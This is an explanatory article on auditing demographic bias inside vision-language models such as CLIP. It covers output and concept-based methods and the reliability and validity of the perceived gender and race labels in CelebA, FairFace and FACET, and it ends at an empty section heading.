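# Auditing demographic bias inside vision-language models when the labels are disputed

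## What is a concept-based audit, and why does it need labels?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. People use these models to search photo collections, sort images into categories, and describe scenes or answer questions about them. The models learn from very large collections of images and text, mostly from the internet, and they learn the social patterns in that data too, so a search for "CEO" may return mostly men. An audit for demographic bias checks whether a model treats people differently by gender, race, age or skin tone.

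Most audits examine only a model's outputs. A newer kind, the concept-based audit, examines the activity inside the network. The auditor looks for activity associated with human concepts such as "female" or "elderly" and measures how it relates to the model's behaviour. This requires someone to decide which people in the pictures are female or elderly, or which words stand for those concepts.

### One space for pictures and words

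CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the model that most of these audits examine. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Pictures and phrases thereby become points in one shared embedding space, and cosine similarity measures how close two of them lie:

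$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. During training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers the similarity of the other N² − N possible pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Training uses no fixed list of demographic categories, so whatever CLIP learns about "woman" or "elderly" comes from the text that people put next to pictures.

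The shared space makes it easy to classify an image. A user writes one caption per class ("A photo of a nurse", "A photo of a doctor"), the text encoder embeds the captions, and CLIP measures how similar the image is to each one. A softmax function turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to one. For retrieval, the user supplies one caption, and CLIP ranks a collection of images by their similarity to it.

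Generative models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL answer in words. LLaVA joins a vision encoder to a language model (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*). In such a model, the image becomes a sequence of visual tokens, one vector per patch, which pass through the same layers as the words of the question (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*). An auditor of LLaVA therefore usually studies a written answer, which can change with the wording of the question, while an auditor of CLIP studies a similarity score.

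### Measuring bias from the outside

An output-only test compares a model's answers, rankings or classifications across groups of people. Hamidieh and colleagues ran one on four versions of CLIP. They turned 374 words into captions, retrieved the 100 closest faces for each caption from a dataset with equal numbers in each race and gender group, and counted how many came from each group. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces that one version returned were of Indian women.

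Radford and colleagues had already tested CLIP's classifications in a similar way. They gave the model 10,000 faces and added classes such as "criminal" and "gorilla" to the demographic ones. CLIP put about 14% of the faces labelled Black into a non-human class, against under 8% for every other race. It also put 35.0% of children aged three to nine into a crime-related or non-human class, but that share fell to 4.3% when the testers added a "child" class. The model was the same in both runs, so the first run's results partly reflected the testers' choice of classes.

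Two measures recur in this literature. Max Skew suits retrieval. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. For a group *a* and the top *k* results,

$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of group } a}\right)$$

and Max Skew is the largest of these values over all the groups. In their example the target is 40% men and 60% women, and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew for men is ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69 (the paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm). The skew for women is ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29, so Max Skew is 0.29. A ranking that meets every target scores zero.

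Someone has to choose the target. Geyik and colleagues mention that it could be based on the make-up of a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Audits of CLIP commonly use equal shares as the target, in which case the number of categories determines the highest possible score. This maximum is ln 2 (0.69) for two genders and ln 7 (1.95) for seven races, so race and gender scores are not on the same scale.

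Cramér's V suits classification. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, use it on CLIP's guesses at people's occupations. They take all the images of one true profession and count how many people from each demographic group *g* CLIP assigns to each class *k*. That count is O. The expected count E is what the table would hold if group made no difference: the row total times the column total, divided by the number of images N. Then

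$$\chi^2=\sum_{g}\sum_{k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

where G is the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes. V runs from 0 (no association between group and prediction) to 1 (the strongest possible). Among pictures of doctors, CLIP called 78.2% of the women nurses and 39.4% of the men, which gives a V of 0.399. For pictures of nurses V was 0.450. CLIP recognised 83.1% of the women as nurses but only 44.9% of the men, and took a fifth of the men for doctors.

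Both measures need a group label for every image they count. Yasser and colleagues also require at least 20 images per group within a profession. No profession had more than ten images labeled "non-binary", so the gender statistics exclude that group.

### Four steps inside the network

An output test shows that a model is biased but not where in the network the bias is, so Yasser and colleagues look inside the model. Their audit and DeBiasLens, a method from *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026), follow the same four steps with different tools.

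The auditor begins by running images through the model and collecting its activations, the numbers that each part of the network produces for each image. An and colleagues take them from the last layer of CLIP's encoders. Yasser and colleagues split the image encoder's output into the contributions of 384 attention heads (components that combine information from different patches of the picture) and record each head's contribution for 25,416 photographs. This step already involves judgement about people, because someone chose which people the photographs show and how. For example, a concept of old age drawn from celebrity portraits would differ from one drawn from street scenes.

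The second step isolates internal features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so An and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activations using a few active units out of many. Yasser and colleagues use the attention heads as they are. Neither audit uses demographic labels in this step, which involves less human judgement about people than the other steps. An and colleagues did exercise some judgement by choosing face and caption datasets in the hope that demographic units would emerge.

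The audit relies on labels most in the next step, naming the features. An and colleagues sort their examples by demographic label and look for units that are active on at least 90% of the examples in one group and less than 90% in every other group. Of these, they keep the unit with the highest average activity and name it after the group's label, such as "female". Yasser and colleagues instead name heads using text, averaging the embeddings of five phrases per concept. "Female" is the average of "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She", while the phrases for "non-binary" include "Androgynous face". Naming then depends on the auditors' own judgment of which words stand for which people, rather than on the photo annotators' labels.

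In the last step, the auditor relates the named feature to the model's behaviour, usually by ablation, which means removing the feature or averaging it out and then running an output test again. When An and colleagues switched off the gender units in CLIP's image encoder, average Max Skew for gender on occupation searches fell from 0.335 to 0.215. With two genders and equal targets, that is about a change from a 70–30 split to a 62–38 split. Yasser and colleagues averaged out four heads, and V fell much less, from 0.381 to 0.362. Both results are calculated from counts of people by labelled group, so this step needs labels even in the audit that used words to name its features.

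### Three datasets and the people who labelled them

Many of the labels in this work come from a small number of attribute datasets, and three of them matter most here.

CelebA is the oldest of these datasets. Liu, Luo and colleagues built it from pictures of celebrities in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, by the count in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), and each image has 40 true-or-false attributes. Some, such as "eyeglasses", are fairly plain, while others, such as "young", "attractive", "chubby" and "big lips", depend more on the labeller's judgement. Gender is a single attribute, "male", which is marked false for women, and there is no label for race. The celebrities had no say in their labels. Liu and colleagues describe the labellers only as "a professional labeling company". According to a fuller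 description relayed in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the company recruited 50 paid men and women, aged 20 to 30, in mainland China.

The paper that introduced CelebA also contains an early case of feature naming. Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell faces apart, then separately averaged the faces that made a given neuron respond strongly, moderately and weakly. They named one neuron "gender" and another "race" by looking at these averages.

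Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to correct the heavy over-representation of White faces in earlier collections. It contains 108,501 faces, mainly from the photo site Flickr, each labeled with gender (male or female), age band and one of seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from the US Census Bureau's categories, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. They treat Latino as a race that an observer can judge from the face, although the Census often treats it as an ethnicity.

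Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each FairFace image, and a label was kept if at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, three new workers judged the image, and it was discarded if they didn't agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo, the dataset's curators, then trained a model on the remaining labels and ran it on the same images. They checked the images where the model and the workers disagreed, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also records. The final labels are therefore majority opinions about strangers' appearance, except for some that the curators settled, and the process removed the hardest faces.

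*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta, 2023) is the most careful of the three about what its labels mean. It labels 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs with 52 occupations and pastimes, from nurse to skateboarder. Trained annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan recorded *perceived* gender presentation (more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes, or outside the binary), perceived age group (under 25, 25 to 65, over 65) and perceived skin tone on a ten-point scale, with three annotators per person for skin tone. There is no race label, on the ground that race is not a visually salient category. Annotators could also answer that they couldn't tell, and age is unknown for 21% of the people and skin tone for 37%. About 33,000 people carry the male-presenting label, 10,000 the female-presenting one and 95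 the label outside the binary. Gustafson and colleagues say that they would have preferred self-identification, but they were working with existing photographs and couldn't ask the people in them.

So all three datasets record perceived attributes rather than self-identified ones. This is normal for the field. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that people in image datasets seldom supply their own demographic details, so most such labels are proxies based on annotators' perceptions.

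Auditors tend to drop the word "perceived" when they describe demographic labels. Yasser and colleagues list FACET's categories as gender (male, female, non-binary) and age (young, middle, older). *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also tests on FACET, calls the labelled value the "true gender". Gustafson and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that an image could show a person's true gender.

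### The dispute

Critics can object that the audit's claims about a model rest on workers' quick judgments of faces. A worker glances at a face and picks a category, which becomes its label. Auditors use these labels to name a unit, and the name becomes a claim about what the model represents. If the workers rely heavily on hair length, a unit that tracks long hair could pass the naming test and enter the audit as "female". *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) argues that annotators' bias is unavoidable in image data unless the people pictured describe themselves. It also reports doubt about whether internal bias matters much, since several studies found that bias in an embedding space does not always carry over into the tasks people use a model for. Others reply that nobody can guarantee that it won't carry over.

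Defenders answer that outputs can hide things an auditor would want to know. Marin-Llobet and colleagues made more than 800 images of people at work in 15 occupations, with each person's gender impossible to see, and showed them to four generative models. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. When asked to guess the person's gender, the models called 72% to 97% of the babysitters male, yet the visual tokens for babysitters leaned towards *female* words inside the network. An output-only test would have found no bias in the neutral descriptions. It would have detected a male association in the forced guesses but missed the female association inside the network.

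That is a serious argument for looking inside the model, and it doesn't depend on CelebA or FairFace. Marin-Llobet and colleagues scored the tokens against two lists of words, one with "man", "father" and "husband", the other with "woman", "mother" and "wife". But the lists allow only two genders, and they tie gender to family roles, which may be associated with babysitting because of their subject matter. A human checker also had to confirm that each picture was ambiguous, which is another judgement about how gender looks.

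The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. An and colleagues' ablation changed CLIP's search results, and would have done so whatever they had called the units. But we can't tell from the ablation whether those units represent gender, hair, or a Mechanical Turk worker's idea of a woman. The size of the improvement, from 70–30 to 62–38, also depends on FairFace's labels, which were used to count the men and women.

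## What does a demographic label on a photograph measure?

A social scientist would call the label "female" on a photograph a measurement, and would ask what it measures and how well. These questions are easy to miss when an auditor counts the "female" faces in a set of search results, because the label looks like a plain fact about each photograph, like its width in pixels. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these questions into research on algorithmic fairness.

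### A construct and its stand-in

A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach call this step operationalisation, and they argue that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in. For example, some US health systems wanted to give extra help to patients with the greatest need for care, and their software used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black.

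Even height takes some assumptions. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th reading from a ruler is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where ε is the error in that reading. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. Often they don't average out. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so no amount of averaging gives a fair comparison between them.

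Datasets such as FairFace treat annotators much like measuring instruments. Suppose each of three annotators has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others. The majority is then right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, and more annotators would raise that figure. But if they all judge by hair length, they will all make the same mistake about a woman with short hair, and adding annotators will make the dataset look more certain without making it more accurate. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, as there is for height, but whether there is one for "female" depends on which construct the label stands for.

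### One face, several constructs

A trans man early in his transition identifies as a man, but his passport may still list him as female. If he wears a suit and keeps his hair short, his gender presentation is masculine, yet most strangers who see his photograph may take him for a woman. An annotator would then probably label him "female", which matches his legal sex and perceived gender but not his self-identified gender or his presentation.

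Whether a demographic label is wrong depends on the harm the auditor is looking for. Suppose an annotator labels a man in a photograph as a woman, and a model captions the photograph "a woman in a suit". The caption misgenders him, which *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) calls a direct harm to people whose identity differs from their perceived gender. To detect this harm, an auditor needs his own account of his gender. An audit that treats the annotator's label as correct will count the caption as correct too and miss the harm.

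Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants who look like women, and one applicant is a trans man whom strangers take for a woman. Perceived gender is the right measure here, because using his self-identification would count him among the men and hide that the tool marked him down. Legal sex would matter at a border gate that checked faces against the sex marker in a passport. If his passport is marked female, he might get through today and start having trouble once strangers begin to take him for a man.

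Race has at least as many meanings. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches each meaning to the questions it suits:

| Meaning of "race" | How researchers measure it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
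| Self-classification | Boxes on a form, such as a census | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer's judgement at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | An observer's judgement after hearing an accent or learning a surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Discrimination as people experience it |
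| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture, facial features | Discrimination, socioeconomic disparities |

The same person can get different labels depending on how race is measured. Hanna and colleagues mention health studies in which the race people reported differed from the race in their medical records. Self-identification can also change over time. People who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to report a "darker" race in later surveys.

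Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of the table because geneticists and sociologists object to using race to describe it. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, show how ancestry and appearance can lead to different labels. Some people from Northeast India have features more common in East Asia. They belong in a dataset's "Indian" category by origin, but an annotator may well choose "East Asian". This could happen in FairFace, which has both categories and whose annotators saw only the face.

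### Testing the label "female"

Jacobs and Wallach divide the checks on a measurement into reliability and validity. For reliability, they concentrate on test–retest reliability, which means that measuring an unchanged construct again later should give the same result. One model for scoring teachers gave Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The equivalent test for a photograph is to show an annotator the same face again months later.

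They leave out inter-rater reliability, the agreement between different judges, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. This is a problem when their framework is applied to photographs, where the measurement is a judge's opinion and another judge might disagree. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which applies similar ideas to language models, explains why the difference between an unreliable measure and an invalid one matters. If a measure is only unreliable, researchers may be able to improve the instrument and keep their theory of the construct, but an invalid measure may need a different theory. A label can also be reliable but invalid. For example, every annotator might mark the trans man "female" this year and do the same next year.

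Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity and treat validity as a matter of degree. *Face validity* means that the results look plausible. Checking whether the faces marked "female" look right would catch a blunder such as a swapped column, but the checker relies on much the same cues as the annotators did.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. It depends on whether people agree on what the construct means, and whether the measure uses the right evidence and combines it correctly. The label "female" does badly on all three as a measure of self-identified gender, because people dispute what gender is, a face doesn't contain the person's own account, and a true-or-false field like CelebA's can't represent anyone who is neither male nor female. The label does much better as a measure of perceived gender, because a stranger's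 impression is then the right evidence, although a true-or-false field still can't record "I can't tell".

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that those measures must already have been validated. Two risk scores that both count arrests as crimes will probably agree about defendants and share the same flaw. Similarly, two groups of annotators who both judge gender by hair length will agree with each other. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which labels people automatically, takes close agreement with human labels as evidence that its method captures how humans perceive gender. That inference is reasonable within limits, and the paper states explicitly that images can't show a person's actual gender.

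*Discriminant validity* fails when a measure picks up some other construct, as the health software picked up access to care. For "female", the likely other constructs include hair length, make-up and age. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) reports an example involving age in Open Images, a Google collection of about nine million pictures. Annotators had to draw a box around each "girl", and in one picture they boxed only two of several people of similar age. Such age-related problems left more people without boxes in images of women and girls than in images of men and boys. Schumann and colleagues suggest this may be because English speakers call women of any age "girls" but seldom call grown men "boys".

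*Predictive validity* and *hypothesis validity* are mainly about whether a measure is useful. A "female" label should predict related facts that the annotators didn't use, such as the pronouns in a photograph's original caption. It should also support well-established findings, such as that most nurses are women. This second check can mislead, because an annotator who sees a blurred face above a nurse's uniform may guess "female" on the assumption that most nurses are women. The labels will then support the finding because the annotator relied on it.

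That leaves *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens to people when someone uses the measurement. Using a perceived-gender label to check whether a pedestrian detector misses women is fairly safe, but using one to decide who may use a service is much riskier. *Facing Identity* (2024) criticises the creators of Giggle, a women-only app, for using automated gender recognition as if a face could reveal gender identity. Schumann and colleagues released labels of perceived gender presentation for fairness research, but say they don't condone using them to build gender classifiers.

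### The case against the categories

Some critics object to the categories themselves, even when annotators apply them carefully. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, even though institutions and political struggles have created and changed it. The US census relied on interviewers to identify people's race until 1960, when it moved towards asking people themselves, so its data on "race" increasingly measured how people identified themselves rather than how interviewers classified them.

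Hanna and colleagues' most telling example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists found that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, the company defended its product, and hundreds of papers followed. The racial categories came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. Researchers therefore spent years arguing over which fairness formula to apply to racial categories that none of them could define.

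Hanna and colleagues also worry that treating race as simply a property of individuals can make a disparity between groups seem to come from race itself when its cause is racism. Yet they don't want to abolish racial categories, because race affects people's lives even though society constructed it. They are wary of a proposal to replace race with "race-like" groups that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation, partly because people would read those groups as races anyway. They ask researchers to justify their categories and, where possible, to measure race in more than one way. They cite a study that measured race in five ways and got a different picture of inequality from each.

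Dataset builders agree that race has many dimensions but have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Kärkkäinen and Joo reasoned that skin colour captures only one dimension, so FairFace needed annotators to judge race directly. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark to test commercial face-analysis systems, thought racial labels too unstable and used skin type. Their choice makes sense for photographs, because cameras' default settings suit lighter skin. Hanna and colleagues welcome the move towards visible traits but insist that researchers shouldn't equate those traits with race. They also warn that cataloguing facial proportions comes uncomfortably close to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

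*How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 image databases mentioned in recent papers on facial analysis. Of these, 33 had gender labels for individual images, and 15 of the 33 also had race labels. The builders explained how gender labels were assigned in only four of the 33 databases, and how race labels were assigned in only six of the 15, though many wrote at length about lighting and camera angles. One database sorted everyone into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women.

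Scheuerman and colleagues argue that these databases reduce identity to what is visible, so that gender expression stands in for gender identity, and present the result as neutral. They doubt that a universal standard is possible or desirable. They want builders to report who the annotators were, how they defined the categories and which features led them to a label. CelebA provides very little of this information, though FACET, which came out three years after their paper, provides much of it.

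### When perception is the right thing to measure

Defenders of annotators' labels can reasonably reply that people who discriminate act on what they see. A shop guard who follows a customer around hasn't asked how the customer identifies. Hanna and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that observed race may be more useful than self-identification for studying discrimination. Jacobs and Wallach would ideally have people report their own race and gender, and they think that inferring either is likely to do harm even when researchers are careful. Jacobs and Wallach have the better argument for the caption, but Hanna and colleagues have the better one for the recruitment tool, since a self-report would misdescribe how the tool treats the trans man.

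But the reply doesn't justify using just anyone's perception. A recruiter in Brazil might classify the same faces differently from CelebA's young annotators in China. Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that they agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black.

A photograph also shows only what someone could see at first glance. Employers and landlords may respond to an accent or a surname, and Hanna and colleagues classify race inferred from such cues as a different kind of observed race. Auditors can ignore these cues when studying image search, but not when drawing conclusions about hiring.

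Some of the people who wrote CLIP's training captions knew whom they were describing. A news caption that calls a trans man "he" gives CLIP information that an annotator couldn't get from his face. CLIP's grouping of people may therefore differ from the annotators' without either being wrong about the image.

Finally, the defence works only if the auditor keeps the word "perceived" when reporting results. The labels can support the claim that CLIP gives lower ranks to people whom annotators saw as women, but the claim that it gives lower ranks to women also requires evidence that perceived gender nearly always matches actual gender. The two probably match for most people, so a large average gap between men and women is unlikely to disappear if the labels are corrected. However, the errors will fall mainly on trans and non-binary people, and an average can hide even large effects on a small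 group.

### Deciding what to measure before measuring it

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) develop the earlier framework into a procedure for evaluating generative AI. They borrow four levels from political science. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word such as "gender". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, for example "whether most adults in the United States who saw this photograph would take the person for a woman". *Instruments* are the means of measuring it, including the annotators, their instructions and the voting rule. *Measurements* are the resulting labels.

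Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. Annotators then have to supply their own definitions, which may differ. CelebA's "male" attribute fits this description well. FACET's builders did more to define the concepts behind their labels.

Critics and defenders of labels tend to confuse the conceptual question of whether strangers' perceptions should matter in an audit with the operational question of whether asking three Mechanical Turk workers is a good way to find out those perceptions. Making the definition explicit separates the two. Trans people, for instance, have a stake in the conceptual question, and they can argue about a written definition without knowing anything about annotation software.

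Wallach and colleagues also insist that researchers validate an instrument again whenever they use it for a new purpose. CelebA's labels were first used to train programs that recognise facial attributes. An auditor who uses them to name a feature inside CLIP can't assume they suit that purpose just because they are widely used. The framework doesn't determine which definition to choose, and Wallach and colleagues admit that no definite point exists at which a measure becomes valid enough, but they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

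### Is disagreement an error?

Dehdashtian and colleagues describe annotators' labels as proxies for "the real values", which assumes that each person has a true value that annotators are trying to identify. On that view, disagreement is noise, and a majority vote reduces it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. It reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argues that annotators often disagree because their experiences have led them to see things differently. A majority vote then discards the minority's view and records the majority's as fact. The paper also argues that common agreement statistics make this worse, because a dataset builder can improve the score by dropping annotators who dissent.

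Some of their strongest evidence comes from judgements about text. In one study they cite, changing the make-up of an annotator panel changed 14% of the decisions about whether comments were toxic. In another, on hate speech in conflict zones, disagreement reached 71%. People may well disagree less about faces than about insults, so these numbers don't apply to the label "female", but the argument about voting still does.

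Suppose 60% of observers would see a particular face as a woman's. If the label stands for self-identified gender, the person's own answer is correct and some of the observers are wrong, but polling strangers is a poor way to find out which. If the label stands for perceived gender, the correct value is the 60% itself. A majority vote of three annotators would produce "female" 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time and "male" the other 35.2%, and neither label would show that observers disagree. So anyone who defends annotators' labels as records of perception has a reason to keep the individual votes.

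Munir and colleagues go too far if their point is that all disagreement is informative. Annotators sometimes press the wrong key, and we learn nothing about society from those mistakes. Skin tone is also closer to height than to toxicity, in that some disagreement is measurement error caused by lighting and screens, and averaging several ratings should remove some of it.

Asking the same annotators twice would help separate guessing from consistent disagreement. People who change their answers are probably guessing. If two annotators give opposite answers and both repeat them a month later, they either see the face differently or mean different things by "female". An auditor can't make this distinction if the dataset keeps only the final label for each photograph.

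## How far do annotators and datasets agree?

CelebA gives one final label per attribute and no record of who chose it, so checking how reliable the labels are requires labeling the faces again. This is worth doing because researchers still use the dataset heavily. *Attention IoU* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used benchmarks for removing bias from models, commonly with "blond hair" as the attribute to predict and "male" as the protected attribute.

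### Labelling CelebA a second time

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA faces for all 40 attributes. They agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 attributes. They disagreed about eyeglasses on three faces, all of people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 faces, close to the 500 expected if both had answered by tossing a coin.

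The same study looked for photographs that appear twice in CelebA, because both copies should have the same labels. A face-recognition program picked out likely copies, and the researchers checked them by eye until they had 5,068 pairs showing the same picture, apart from edits such as a change in brightness.

| Attribute | Two new annotators disagreed (1,000 faces) | CelebA's own labels differed (5,068 duplicate pairs) |
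|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 (0.3%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| Bald | 18 (1.8%) | 25 (0.5%) |
| Male | 23 (2.3%) | 12 (0.2%) |
| Blond hair | 101 (10.1%) | 112 (2.2%) |
| Young | 169 (16.9%) | 190 (3.7%) |
| Attractive | 377 (37.7%) | 482 (9.5%) |
| Pointy nose | 490 (49.0%) | 860 (17.0%) |
| High cheekbones | 512 (51.2%) | 343 (6.8%) |

The last row is odd because two outsiders couldn't agree on high cheekbones at all, yet CelebA's labels for the two copies matched 93% of the time. The labelling company may have given its staff a rule that the outsiders didn't have, or one person may have labelled both copies. Either way, a dataset's labels can be fairly consistent even when other people can't reproduce them from the category name alone, and an auditor who only checks the dataset against itself won't notice.

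### One-sided errors

Consistent labels can still be wrong, even for plain attributes. The same researchers took the 12 attributes that their annotators had found easy and checked at least 500 CelebA images with each label. Two people labelled every image and settled their differences by discussion. They rejected 43.4% of CelebA's "bald" labels but only 0.41% of its "not bald" labels. They also rejected 57.4% of the positive labels for goatees, but only 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels.

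A figure like 43% is compatible with high overall accuracy because few people in CelebA are bald. About 3% of the duplicate images are labeled "bald". If that share holds for the whole dataset, wrong "bald" labels affect only about 1.3% of the images, and the attribute is correct more than 98% of the time. The errors become a problem when someone uses the images labeled "bald" as examples of baldness.

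Some of these errors may come from the audit itself. The checkers saw cropped faces and rejected 55.8% of the "necklace" labels, but the original labellers may have seen whole pictures in which the necklaces were visible. The baldness errors more likely come from a vague definition, since nobody outside the labelling company knows how little hair counted as bald.

In an earlier check, reported in *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) gave three evaluators 50 positive and 50 negative examples of each attribute. Across all the attributes, CelebA's labels matched the evaluators' judgement 85% of the time, and most of the errors were again among the positives. The labels in Labelled Faces in the Wild, an older collection, matched 72% of the time.

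Terhörst and colleagues also made a new set of labels by training classifiers on the two older datasets and keeping only the confident predictions. The evaluators agreed with every "attractive" label they checked in the new set, but this doesn't show that beauty is objective, because the method had left out the faces on which the classifier was unsure. FairFace's builders likewise threw out faces on which their workers couldn't reach a majority, so the remaining labels will look more reliable than labels on faces in general.

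Label errors also tend to cluster. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used a corrected version of CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels and found that the original errors correlated with smiling, blur and high cheekbones. This label matters little to a fairness audit, but if errors in age or race labels cluster in the same way, a larger dataset won't average them out.

### Allowing for lucky agreement

Percent agreement can make labels look reliable when most items fall into one category. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), coders judged the age of people in AI-generated videos and agreed 89% of the time. But they put 88% of the people in the 20 to 30 age band, so they would often have agreed by chance.

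Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when several raters judge each face. Suppose *n* raters judge each of *N* faces, and *n<sub>ij</sub>* of them put face *i* in category *j*. The agreement on that face is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If two raters choose "woman" and a third chooses "man", one pair out of three agrees, so P is 1/3. Averaging over all the faces gives the observed agreement, P̄. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the raters use each category overall. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all answers that fall in category *j*, then

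$$\bar P_e=\sum_j p_j^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The coders of the generated videos agreed on age 89% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.38. This implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, so their agreement covered less than half of the distance from 82% to 100%.

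Agreement between CelebA's duplicates can also be expressed as kappa. The study of these duplicates divides the number of mismatched pairs by the number expected from random labelling, which equals one minus kappa. Kappa is therefore 0.995 for "male", 0.90 for "young" and 0.81 for "attractive". For "bald" it is 0.92, although more than 99% of the pairs match.

These figures come from celebrity portraits, while the models under audit learned from ordinary web pictures. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, labelled people in a collection of web images and captions that developers had used to train several vision-language models. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each person from a cropped picture:

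| Attribute | Choices (plus "unsure") | All three workers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, merged into lighter and darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |

Workers chose each person's ethnicity from FairFace's seven race groups plus "other". At least two of the three workers agreed for 90.1% of the people. Under FairFace's two-out-of-three rule, about 39% of the people would have received a label that one of the three workers hadn't chosen. FairFace uses different photographs, so its share may differ, but it can't be worked out from the published labels. Garcia and colleagues suspect that even the modest agreement on ethnicity is partly due to the workers' similar backgrounds, since about three-quarters of them came from the United States.

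### Race labels across datasets

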